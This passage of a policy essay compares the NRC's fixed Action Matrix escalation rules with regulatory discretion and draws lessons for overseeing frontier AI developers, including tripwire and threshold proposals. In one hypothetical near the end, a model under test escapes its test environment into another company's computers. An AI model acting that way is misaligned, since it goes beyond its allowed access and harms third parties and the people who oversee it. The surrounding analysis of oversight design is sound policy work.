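# Predetermined escalation rules versus regulatory discretion in frontier AI oversight

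## How the Action Matrix turns findings into regulatory action

When a regulator learns that a company's safety is slipping, it can follow a schedule it published beforehand that sets a response for each degree of decline, or it can study the case and then decide what to do. Governments now face this choice over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nuclear regulators faced it decades earlier, and one of them has used a published schedule long enough to leave a record.

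The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian power reactors. Since 2000 it has sorted them using a table called the Action Matrix, which replaced an older rating system. The table assigns each reactor to one of five columns based on inspection findings and measurements, and sets the agency's response for each column. A trigger is a condition that sets off a response, such as a measured value or a type of incident. An escalation rule says in advance what the regulator will do when a trigger occurs. The Action Matrix is a set of escalation rules, though the rules are looser at the top of the scale. Staff apply it under a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), whose objectives include helping managers reach "timely and predictable decisions".

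### Indicators, findings and colours

Part of the evidence comes from the licensee, the company that holds the reactor's operating licence. About three weeks after each quarter ends, it sends the NRC performance indicators, which are counts and rates that track how the plant is running. They cover parts of seven "cornerstones", areas such as emergency preparedness, workers' exposure to radiation, and the systems that keep a fault from growing into an accident. In one example from the manual, three radiation-protection occurrences in a single quarter move an indicator out of its normal band.

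The rest comes from inspection. Every site has at least two resident inspectors, and specialist teams visit as well. As Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, explained when she was the NRC's executive director for operations (its most senior staff official), the routine or "baseline" inspections concentrate on what the indicators miss or cover only in part. An inspector who finds that the licensee has fallen short records a finding, unless the shortfall is minor. Staff then put the finding through the significance determination process, a set of procedures for judging how much it matters to safety or security, and give it a colour:

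- Green for very low significance
- White for low
- Yellow for moderate
- Red for high

Indicators use the same four colours. The NRC designed the system so that crossing a threshold has a similar meaning, and leads staff to consider a similar range of actions, whether it is detected by an indicator or an inspection.

The colour mainly measures risk, not blame. For findings about the equipment that protects the reactor core, analysts estimate how much the deficiency raised the yearly probability of core damage. The NRC has long set the thresholds at powers of ten. An increase below one in a million per year is Green, from one in a million to one in 100,000 is White, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything larger is Red. A Yellow finding can therefore represent ten times the added risk of a White one, which helps explain why the matrix treats the two so differently.

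Few findings are rated more serious than Green. Gavrilas's staff reviewed 84 such findings from the ten years to 2024, about eight a year across more than ninety reactors. Roughly two thirds came to light because the problem became apparent on its own, or because inspectors were following up an event or sampling how the plant dealt with known problems. The others came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

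### The five columns

The colours of all the open inputs together determine the column. The agency's commissioners voted in January 2026 to loosen the entry criteria (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), and the new criteria, listed below, took effect on 14 May. Until then, three White inputs in one area were enough for Column 3.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | Who meets the licensee | Further action |
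|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Only Green inputs, leaving aside White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline programme | No special meeting | None |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more White inputs, no Yellow or Red | Baseline plus procedure 95001 | Branch chief or division director | None beyond the inspection |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow input | Baseline plus procedure 95002 | Regional administrator | None beyond the inspection; a possible meeting with the commissioners after three years |
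| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Baseline plus procedure 95003 | Executive director for operations, and the commissioners, normally within six months | A letter recording the licensee's commitments; possibly a demand for information or an order, up to shutdown |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Oversight under a separate process for troubled plants in shutdown | Executive director and commissioners | Shutdown order |

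In Column 1, the licensee handles its own problems and the NRC continues its baseline programme, which already takes thousands of inspection hours per reactor. In Column 2, the licensee must work out why the deficiency arose, and inspectors use procedure 95001 to review its analysis and repairs. In Column 3, the licensee must also consider whether its safety culture, roughly the attitudes and habits of its staff and managers towards safety, contributed to the problem. The NRC independently assesses how far the problem extends through the plant.

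Oversight increases sharply in Column 4. The NRC expects the licensee to have outsiders assess its safety culture, and inspectors either assess the culture themselves or check the outsiders' work and rely on it. The regional office must issue a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has promised to do. The plant stays in Column 4 until it meets the criteria in that letter, even if inspectors have already closed every coloured finding.

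In an ordinary year, almost everything the NRC does under the matrix falls within the first two columns. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* put 90 of the 95 operating reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second. Gavrilas counted only two plants that had moved into Column 3 since 2016.

### A White finding followed by a Yellow one

In the manual's worked example, inspectors record a White finding at a plant in the first quarter, and the licensee gets no credit for having identified it. The plant enters Column 2, and the NRC must carry out a 95001 inspection. Inspectors complete it in the third quarter, are satisfied with the repairs and close the finding. In the same quarter, a Yellow input appears in the same cornerstone.

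The plant moves to Column 3, effective from the start of the third quarter. A single Yellow input is enough for this move, and the earlier White input neither speeds it up nor makes it worse. The NRC must now carry out a 95002 inspection, and the inspection the plant has just passed does not count towards it. The plant remains in Column 3 until inspectors conclude that the licensee has evaluated the problems properly and dealt with them.

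In Column 3, the regional administrator, who runs one of the NRC's regional offices, or a deputy also meets the company's senior management, normally in public, and signs the letter that tells the licensee where it stands. The region has to consider whether one extra team inspection of how the plant finds and fixes its own problems would be worthwhile over the next two years. If inspectors find that a weak safety culture contributed and the company had failed to notice, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment. But Column 3 brings no fine or order. The table's entry under regulatory actions is "supplemental inspection only", apart from a possible discussion at a yearly meeting of senior managers.

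If both inputs had been Yellow and open at the same time, the plant would have gone to Column 4. A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the licensee at the end of their visit, although staff may need months more to settle its colour. Two findings can therefore overlap even if inspectors closed the first before anyone knew the colour of the second. In an NRC example, inspectors close a plant's old Yellow finding midway through the first quarter. In March another team presents an apparent violation, and near the end of June staff decide that it too is Yellow. The new finding counts from 1 January, when the old one was still open, so the plant belongs in Column 4 from January. A manager who thought this too harsh could not move the plant back and could only request a deviation, a written departure from the prescribed response that only the executive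 director can approve.

The rules for moving back to a less serious column are just as strict. If a White indicator recovers before the supplemental inspection happens, staff open a substitute finding of the same colour, so the plant cannot leave its column by waiting for a bad quarter to drop out of the figures. A colour under appeal still counts until the NRC tells the licensee in writing that the appeal has succeeded. The licensee does benefit from a rule that staff should not double-count an indicator and a finding with the same underlying cause. If staff can choose which of the two to leave out, they should pick the combination that gives the more serious column.

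### Specific duties and fixed responses

Arguments about schedules like this one involve three distinct terms. A *rule* specifies in advance what someone must do, as in "drive under 55 miles an hour". A *standard*, such as "drive safely", leaves someone to judge afterwards what the duty required. A police officer needs only a speed reading to enforce the rule, but has to weigh the road, the weather and the traffic to enforce the standard. *Regulatory discretion* is the regulator's freedom to choose whether and how to respond after seeing the facts of a case. The speed limit is still a rule when an officer uses discretion to let a driver doing 70 go with a warning.

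Anyone designing oversight of frontier AI therefore has two decisions to make. One is how specific to make the developer's duties. The other is how far to fix the regulator's response when a developer falls short. People often run these together, perhaps because "rules-based regulation" can describe either, but each can go either way without the other:

- **Specific duty, open response.** California's frontier AI statute of 2025 gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident. If one misses the deadline, the state's attorney general decides whether to sue, and the size of any penalty depends on how serious the violation was.
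- **Specific duty, fixed response.** Suppose a legislature kept the same fifteen-day deadline and added a set penalty for each day of delay, which the regulator had to collect. Nobody would then need to decide anything except what day the report arrived.
- **General duty, open response.** The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a phrase that leaves a great deal to later judgment. The European Commission may then ask for corrective measures or impose a fine, or may do neither.
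- **General duty, fixed response.** US reactor licensees must promptly identify and correct conditions that threaten quality. No number defines "promptly". Yet if staff decide that a company's failure to correct a problem was of Yellow significance, a Column 3 inspection follows.

The last combination suggests that, contrary to a common assumption, a regulator can commit itself to a response before it can write precise technical requirements. The NRC does write many precise requirements, but the matrix depends on a way of grading failures rather than on those requirements. An AI regulator that could not yet specify what a safe training run looks like might still be able to grade lapses by seriousness and publish what it would do at each grade. It might not be able to grade them reliably, however, and the NRC's practice shows how heavily the matrix depends on that step.

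### Where judgment remains inside the matrix

Settling the colours requires judgement, but once staff have done so, finding the column is close to arithmetic. In the three cornerstones closest to the reactor core, staff rely heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of equipment and people. The result can depend on assumptions that reasonable engineers dispute, such as how long a pump had been unable to start, or whether operators would have noticed in time. In other areas, staff work from set criteria. They also have a qualitative procedure for cases that the usual tools do not fit. A panel of NRC staff reviews any finding that may be above Green. The licensee can contest the analysis at a conference before the decision becomes final, and can appeal afterwards.

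Much of the discretion that the matrix removes from the choice of response thus returns earlier, when the agency assigns a colour to a finding. A White finding leads to a check by inspectors and a talk with a branch chief, while a Yellow finding leads to a wider investigation and a public meeting with the head of the region. A licensee that wants to avoid Column 3 has good reason to contest the colour, since it has little to gain from arguing about the response. The agency can also move the thresholds for colours without altering the matrix. In August 2026 the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed a "substantial potential for overexposure" to radiation from the list of conditions that make a finding worse than Green.

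Deciding who gets credit for discovering a problem is another judgment that can directly affect a plant's column. A White finding that the licensee identified itself no longer counts towards the column, although inspectors still review the repair. Gavrilas thought that about 20 percent of the White findings in her staff's ten-year review might qualify, but she could not be more precise because past inspection reports did not always make clear who deserved the credit. The commissioners accepted the change and, as Safford recorded, told staff to define a licensee-identified White finding clearly. If a plant has one White finding and nothing else, that definition determines whether it is placed in Column 1 or Column 2.

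Staff can also leave a finding out of the count if it concerns an old design error. The licensee must have found the error through a voluntary effort and must correct it within a reasonable time. Routine checks must have been unlikely to catch it, and it must not reflect how the plant performs today. This exception is meant to reward companies for looking for hidden faults before an emergency exposes them. A regional division director makes the decision after consulting headquarters, and the decision does not count as a deviation. In the manual's example, a plant with a Yellow indicator and a Yellow finding of this kind goes to Column 3, while two ordinary Yellow inputs would have sent it to Column 4. The NRC still inspects the old error separately.

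The columns differ in how tightly they bind the agency. Columns 2 and 3 are the firmest, since each prescribes a particular inspection and a meeting at a particular level. Column 4 requires an inspection and a letter of commitments, but officials need only consider the stronger measures, a demand for information or an order, and may decide against both. Column 5 has no colour test. Staff ask whether they still have reasonable assurance that the company will operate safely, looking for signs such as repeated serious violations or a management that keeps failing to fix known problems. If they lack that assurance, the NRC must order a shutdown, but the test is fully a standard, so staff must use their judgment. The matrix therefore binds the NRC more tightly on how closely it inspects and which officials attend meetings than on what it orders a company to do.

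The NRC handles deliberate violations, violations that obstruct its work and violations that cause actual harm largely outside the matrix, under a separate enforcement policy, because a measure of risk does not describe them adequately. Any underlying safety deficiency still gets a colour and enters the matrix. If AI regulation followed this model, a developer that hid test results from its regulator would face ordinary enforcement for the concealment, and the escalation schedule would cover only the safety problems the results revealed, if any. The manual also preserves the NRC's power to take any action it needs to under the Atomic Energy Act, whatever column a plant is in.

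### Who can act against a frontier AI developer

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation under the state's frontier AI law, and New York's will be able to seek penalties under its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, from January 2027. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and carries no legal penalties. The European, Californian and New York laws set duties and cap penalties, but let the enforcing authority decide whether to act and how severely. None of the three has a schedule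 like the NRC's, which ties specified declines in safety to specified responses.

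## The case for fixing the regulator's response in advance

For its first twenty-five years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no predetermined schedule of responses. Its officials scored reactors, argued about them and decided case by case what to do, much as officials in Brussels and Sacramento now can with AI developers. By the late 1990s, both the reactor companies and critics who thought the NRC was too soft on them wanted to remove some of that discretion.

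### Scores and the watch list

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing each plant's overall performance through the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2017), staff did this every 12 to 24 months, grading each plant in seven areas that they later cut to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. Scores ran from 1, for high performance, to 3, for acceptable performance. Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, pointed out that even a company that let its reactor melt down could do no worse than a 3. He followed reactor safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the NRC.

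A poor score did not commit the NRC to any particular response. In the late 1980s its senior managers began meeting to decide which plants belonged on a "watch list", but the head of a region could veto the outcome, and the decisions did not always fit the plant's data. The NRC later acknowledged that many people who dealt with the process found it "very subjective". A listed plant usually faced a meeting with the commissioners and a shutdown of one or two years, which could cost $250 million to $500 million in the dollars of the time. Yet Dresden, a plant in Illinois, was on the list for nearly eight of SALP's last ten years, and Lochbaum complained that the NRC did little during that period beyond monitoring the plant.

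The nuclear industry objected to the unpredictability. Joe Colvin, president of its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that the NRC was enforcing an "inherently subjective" idea of what mattered (Newswise, *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*). He said enforcement actions unrelated to safety had risen dramatically.

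The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had the opposite worry. Its *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) found that the NRC had no guidelines on when to shut a plant down, and had closed some plants while leaving others with similar problems running. Its later *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) found that the NRC had let long-standing safety problems persist at some plants until conditions got worse. The agency had trusted the plants' built-in backup systems and relied heavily on operators' promises to make changes. It had also been slow to use the watch list. Consultants had identified ten plants that were not on the list but had indicators similar to those of plants that were, according to extracts from the 1997 report in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013).

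In 1998 the Senate added pressure from the industry's side. Mother Jones' *Senator Strangelove* (1999) recounts that Senator Pete Domenici, who thought the NRC's rules too strict, threatened to cut its budget by $90 million. In the NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), Shirley Ann Jackson warned that a proposal before the Appropriations Committee would eliminate more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff, over 500 of them from reactor oversight. Under the milder bill that followed, the NRC estimated that it would have to cut about 170 posts by the end of fiscal 2000. In July a Senate subcommittee held its first hearing on the agency in more than four years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), testimony given the same day, again described weaknesses in how the NRC handled problem plants.

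Critics called the NRC arbitrary and said it was both too harsh and too slow. The agency's staff had already proposed adding up scores for inspection findings and comparing the totals with thresholds, but the commissioners disliked the scoring. The Nuclear Energy Institute offered a rival plan to measure plants with objective indicators and use thresholds to sort them into three bands: one where the company dealt with its own problems, one where the regulator stepped in, and one for unacceptable performance. Those bands became the five columns of the Action Matrix. Companies, state officials and public-interest groups worked on the design at a four-day workshop that autumn and broadly agreed on its principles.

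The industry's role is a reason for some suspicion. One of the new system's stated aims was to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden, and companies that know when the NRC will step in also know when it will leave them alone. Lochbaum's support is stronger evidence than the industry's because his organisation wanted tougher oversight. He called the new process the second-best thing the NRC had done in four decades, because it "forces the NRC off the bench". He also noted that only two reactors had been shut for more than a year in the new system's first sixteen years, compared with nearly two a year under SALP. He recognised that this could mean that companies were fixing problems sooner or that the NRC had become less aggressive, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

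### Foreseeable costs and equal treatment

A company that knows how much a decline in safety will cost it can weigh that against the cost of prevention. Suppose managers at a plant in 1990 were considering $10 million of overdue maintenance. If they skipped it, the plant might end up on the watch list and lose $300 million. If they put the chance of that at 2 percent, they would expect to lose $6 million and would skip the work, but at 5 percent they would expect to lose $15 million and would do it. Either estimate was reasonable under SALP, so the NRC's power to punish did not reliably affect what companies did beforehand.

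The matrix removes part of this guesswork. Managers still cannot be sure whether a neglected pump will fail or what colour the finding will be, but they know which inspection a Yellow finding brings and who will attend the meeting. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2017) states that the agency aims to make its actions "objective, predictable, and transparent".

Advance notice is more useful when protections take a long time to build, as they often do in AI. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that a developer that knows which capabilities will trigger which protections can forecast when its models will reach them and hire accordingly. Karnofsky cited Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to expand quickly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of safeguards in time. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a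 financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he has close ties to the developers he says would benefit. The planning argument does not depend on his word, though, because a security team that needs a year to protect a model against theft has to start before anyone knows whether the model will be dangerous.

Equal treatment is a separate argument for fixing the response in advance, and it would hold even if companies didn't plan ahead. Before 2000, how the NRC treated a plant depended partly on its region, because regional offices weighed similar problems differently and each regional head had a veto. Under the matrix, two plants with the same open findings belong in the same column. If the NRC treats one more leniently, the other plant's company can cite the matrix to object, and so can members of the public.

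Unequal treatment would also affect competition among AI developers. If a regulator made one company hold back a model and let its rival release a similar one, the cautious company would lose customers and the rest of the industry would learn that caution is a competitive disadvantage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem that exists without any regulator. Each developer currently writes its own thresholds and often tests them in private, so a company with weak thresholds can claim to be as safe as its competitors, which then face pressure to weaken theirs.

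However, a schedule ensures that cases are treated alike only in the respects it lists. The NRC makes an exception for old design errors, a difference that its colour ratings alone would not capture, and it had a large fleet of broadly similar reactors from which to learn about such differences. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that writing a rule in advance is most worthwhile when the same situation keeps recurring. That condition may be harder to meet in frontier AI, where there are few developers and their models change every few months.

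### What officials have to give away

The third argument is that fixing the response in advance reduces the risk of capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. When an official can choose between a shutdown and a stern letter, the company has a reason to influence the choice. Even without a bribe, it may have a friendly senator, a future job to offer, or the power to make the official's life unpleasant. If a published rule already requires the shutdown, the company gains very little by lobbying that official about the response.

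Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole set out the standard model of regulatory capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress pays a firm to provide a service and relies on an agency to investigate the firm. The firm's costs depend on its natural efficiency and its effort to save money, but Congress sees only the total. An efficient firm can therefore pass itself off as an inefficient one, make less effort and still collect the higher payment. Economists call this surplus an information rent.

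The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient. It cannot forge this proof, but it can hide it and tell Congress that it found nothing. If Congress sees the proof, it cuts the payment and the firm loses its rent, *R*, so the firm would pay up to *R* for the agency's silence. Favours are an inefficient way to pay officials, and each dollar of benefit to them costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the waste per dollar of benefit. The firm's largest possible offer is therefore worth *R*/(1 + λ) to the officials.

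If the rent is $60 million and λ is 1, half of what the firm spends on favours is wasted, so it can offer officials favours worth up to $30 million. Congress can keep the agency honest by rewarding it with at least $30 million for producing the proof, or it can make the agency's silence less valuable to the firm by shrinking the rent. It can do this by requiring less cost-cutting from inefficient firms, so that an efficient firm gains less by posing as one. This wastes some money on costs that an inefficient firm could have avoided. Laffont and Tirole found that the best defence against capture includes accepting some of this waste to reduce the rent.

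This result only partly supports fixed rules, though people often cite it in their favour. In the model, Congress decides in advance how it will respond to each report the agency might make. The agency has no discretion over the response, but it controls the evidence, so the firm can still capture the agency. The equivalent at the NRC would be calling a Yellow finding White.

Fixing the response still helps because officials can then favor a company only in how they grade the evidence, not also in how they respond to it, and lenient responses are harder to police. When an official responds patiently to a serious finding, outsiders can rarely tell whether the official was captured or thought patience was wise. Hiding or downgrading evidence usually means overruling an analyst or ignoring a document, and someone may notice. The model also implies that a schedule with many small steps should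 put less pressure on the people who assign the grades, because a large jump in severity between two grades makes the lower grade worth more to the company.

The pressure in 1998 was cruder, with senators openly threatening the agency's budget. Fixed responses offer some protection here too. An agency that decides case by case can appease a hostile committee by quietly going easier on a few plants, whereas one with a published schedule has to change the schedule or depart from it in writing. But the NRC wrote its schedule when that pressure was at its height, and legislators who cannot influence individual cases may try to influence the thresholds instead.

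### Why an honest regulator may break its promise

A regulator that nobody has captured can still fail to do what it said it would. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called this problem time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper mainly about economic policy. They explained that a plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out, because people have acted in the meantime.

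"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses a flood plain as an example. The government would rather nobody built there, and says it will not pay for dams and levees. But if people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes worth the cost. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build. This can happen even if the government is neither foolish nor corrupt. It makes the best choice available at each moment and still ends up with a worse result than if it had been unable to change its mind.

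Suppose an AI regulator announces that it will halt any model that reaches a certain dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. A developer is about to spend $3 billion training a model that will probably have that capability. Finishing the safeguards by release would cost $300 million more than finishing them afterwards, because the developer would have to hire quickly and take engineers off other work. It decides to finish them afterwards. When the model is released, tests show that it has the capability, and the safeguards need another six months of work.

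The $3 billion is gone whatever the regulator does, but it has bought a finished model that people want to use. Each month the regulator compares two options:

| Cost for one month | Halt the model | Let it run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost sales | $300 million | none |
| Customers' lost use | $150 million | none |
| Expected damage from an accident | none | $400 million (a 1 percent chance of $40 billion) |
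| **Total** | **$450 million** | **$400 million** |

Waiting is $50 million cheaper than halting the model for a month, so the regulator waits. The figures are the same every month, so it keeps waiting until the safeguards are ready six months later. By then the public has borne about $2.4 billion of expected damage. Halting the model for all six months would have cost $2.7 billion, so each decision to wait was right given the regulator's position at the time. But both totals are far above the $300 million that would have avoided the whole problem.

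The developer can do this arithmetic too. If it believes the regulator will wait, skipping the early work saves it $300 million. If it is certain of a halt, skipping the work costs it six months of sales, or $1.8 billion, so it prepares the safeguards and the regulator never has to order a halt. The entire benefit of the rule comes from the threat of a halt, so the developer has to believe the threat before it decides whether to spend the money.

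Publishing a schedule would not make it credible if the official who would impose the halt could also waive it. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly does this by letting only its most senior staff official approve deviations. Congress went further with banks in 1991, when it required supervisors to act as a bank's capital fell below set levels.

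The example also shows the argument's limit. The threat of a halt works here because the developer could have prevented the trigger and knew how. If a faulty test or an unforeseeable danger sets off the trigger, the threat has not improved anyone's behaviour. The halt then costs $450 million a month to avoid $400 million of expected damage, and the regulator gains only a reputation for keeping its word for the difference. That reputation may be worth having, but only if the trigger usually catches companies that could have acted differently.

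### Triggers proposed for AI

Several writers have proposed fixing responses to AI risk in advance. In what Karnofsky calls an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model has a stated capability, stated protections will be in place, and that it will delay its work or the release if necessary to ensure this. He calls the triggering capability a *tripwire* and suggested a set of them in a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty between states. Anterola and colleagues (July 2026) proposed the same minimum thresholds for all developers.

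| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment (Karnofsky) | In his main example, a model can guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction | Release it only where users reliably fail to get such help, and store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it; otherwise do not release or even keep it | The developer at first, with outside auditors; regulators later |
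| Tripwire capabilities (Karnofsky) | Any of six capabilities | Demanding protections, with a delay if they are not ready | Left open |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Training above a set amount of computation; then a finding of unacceptable risk | Audits; then a pause in development | Government AI safety institutes make the finding; member states impose the pause |
| Common thresholds (Anterola and colleagues) | For automated AI research, progress at five times the usual rate for three months | Left to developers' own frameworks for now | Nobody yet; a future oversight body |

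Karnofsky's main example, which is more specific than the table suggests, is a model that could give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than roughly 10 percent chance of making a weapon. Testing this directly would mean making a weapon, so developers have to rely on substitutes. They might set volunteers a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty or, far more cheaply, check whether the model can answer biology questions. A model that fails the easy test is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes needs a harder test. For each tripwire, Karnofsky therefore also describes a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could practically run. If a model passes it, he thinks developers should assume that the model may well have the capability.

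The six capabilities are helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, helping a modestly funded state make far worse ones, making mass persuasion much cheaper, greatly strengthening a state's cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws, and automating AI research. Karnofsky chose them partly by the scale of harm, looking for a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He also required that the protections be hard to build, because he reasoned that a developer should apply a cheap fix without waiting for a trigger.

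He also makes an argument for settling these matters early that has no close parallel in the nuclear case. People disagree sharply about whether dangerous AI capabilities will arrive soon, late or never. Those who expect them soon can support an if-then commitment because it will bring protections soon, and those who doubt they will ever arrive can support it because, if they are right, it will require little more than some testing. The two groups would find it much harder to agree after a test had come back positive and a particular company stood to lose money.

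Karnofsky did not think the commitments were ready to become law in 2024. He expected voluntary versions to come first and regulation to follow once some had proved practical, perhaps within two years or so. He accepted that early voluntary commitments might contain escape clauses, which would let a developer stop complying if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Such a clause brings back the time inconsistency that the commitment was meant to prevent, since the pressure to use it will be greatest when the commitment is most burdensome. The developers' own commitments have already changed a good deal, and Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped cyber attacks as a category.

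A fixed trigger does not always come with a fixed response. Karnofsky observed that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed the capability levels that would cause concern but let the company decide case by case which protections each one required. The company therefore knew in advance when it would have to choose a response, but had not committed to any particular one.

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has two triggers. The first is the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Scholefield and colleagues left the threshold to the AI safety institutes, and the proposals they reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Crossing the threshold brings audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. The second and more important trigger is an institute's judgment that the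 risk is unacceptable, which obliges the member states to make sure that development pauses. Column 5 of the Action Matrix likewise requires a shutdown after a judgment about safety. Enforcing the treaty would be difficult. Scholefield and colleagues say that the United States and China would both have to join, and each would then have to halt its own companies because of a finding that its government might dispute.

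Anterola and colleagues offer the most exact trigger. OpenAI's framework refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to a doubling of the rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to twelve months of extra progress, since three months at five times the normal rate yields fifteen months of progress and a year at double the rate yields twenty-four. The paper adopts the five-times version as a minimum for everyone and measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The baseline must come from a fixed period in the past, because if it rose along with the models, progress could speed up enormously without appearing unusual.

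The paper tested its trigger, progress at five times the normal rate, on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's scores had risen 16 points in the previous 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The baseline was about 16 points a year, so progress was roughly 2.7 times the normal rate, well below the trigger. Anyone with the scores and dates can repeat the calculation, which was not true of the old watch list. But the paper could not produce an equally usable trigger for biological weapons, because no single existing test covers the whole path from idea to attack, is accepted by all the main developers and is still hard enough to tell strong models apart.

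None of these proposals applies the Action Matrix to AI, though Scholefield and colleagues cite the NRC's numerical goal on core damage as a model for limits on AI risk. The matrix responds to a decline in a company's safety performance, whereas the proposals mostly respond to an increase in a model's capabilities, which can happen at a developer whose safety work is excellent. A regulator that adopted all four would still have no schedule of responses for a developer that kept missing reporting deadlines, ignored its own test results or left known security holes open. The treaty's audits of security and management would find such lapses, but its pause depends on the risk from the model, and it has no graded response to the lapses themselves.

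### Stopping just short of the line

One objection to fixed rules is that a company that knows exactly where the line is can stop just short of it. This is often harmless, just as drivers who keep exactly to a safe speed limit are doing what the law intended. It becomes a problem when a company can change the measurement without reducing the danger. One NRC indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, and in 2016 a fourth such shutdown moved the indicator for Salem Unit 2, in New Jersey, from Green to White. Operators who are one shutdown away from White have a reason to hesitate before shutting down a reactor that needs it. Anterola and colleagues point out that an AI company could delay a model's release so that its progress appeared slower, and they suggest that outside auditors may need to measure models before release.

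A regulator can reduce the problem by putting the line well before the danger. Karnofsky recommends triggering protections when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous capability, before it clearly has it. The NRC based the boundary between Green and White partly on past performance and, according to Lochbaum, chose a level that 95 percent of reactors were already beating. A plant that stays just inside Green therefore still performs roughly as well as most of the industry once did. Inspectors also keep visiting plants whose indicators are all Green, so a manager who improves the numbers by neglecting something else may still get a finding.

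It also helps if near misses count cumulatively. The NRC kept each inspection finding open for at least a year, partly so that it could combine the finding with later ones and identify a wider problem. At first, two White inputs in the same cornerstone moved a plant to Column 3, as one Yellow input did. In 2016 the agency raised the number to three after finding no documented technical basis for two. In May 2026 it removed this route to Column 3 altogether, giving up one of its defences against companies that repeatedly let problems reach White but stop just short of Yellow.

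The temptation also exists when the response is left open. Companies learn from experience how much a discretionary regulator will tolerate, and they can influence that limit in ways they cannot influence a published one. In the cases GAO criticised in 1997, operators avoided tougher action by assuring the NRC that they intended to make changes. Under the matrix, a plant with a Yellow finding gets the 95002 inspection regardless of its managers' assurances.

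## The case for leaving the response to the regulator's judgment

A plant with a Yellow finding gets the same inspection whether its managers were careless or unlucky. People who favour regulatory discretion see this as a defect. They want officials to use everything they know about a company, including facts that nobody thought to write into a schedule.

Suppose two AI developers each report that a model under test got out of its test environment and into another company's computers. One developer noticed within an hour, stopped the test and rang the regulator. The other heard about it three weeks later from the company that owned the computers, and cannot find its logs. A schedule with a single entry for unauthorised access would require the same response to both.

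The regulator could add to its rules a lighter response for incidents that a developer finds and reports itself, but someone would first have to think of the distinction and define it. The NRC used the Action Matrix for about twenty-six years before it stopped counting White findings that licensees had identified themselves. An official with discretion could make the distinction the first time it mattered. She could also fit the response to the cause, perhaps by asking a careful developer for a written account and sending auditors to a careless one.

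Discretion may also make companies more candid. If one category of incident automatically halts a release, a developer has a strong reason to describe such an incident as something else. A new AI regulator would depend heavily on what developers told it, whereas the NRC's resident inspectors can see much of what happens at a plant for themselves.

### Rules that catch the wrong cases

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating for its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that it should cover. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour prohibits a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 50 in fog.

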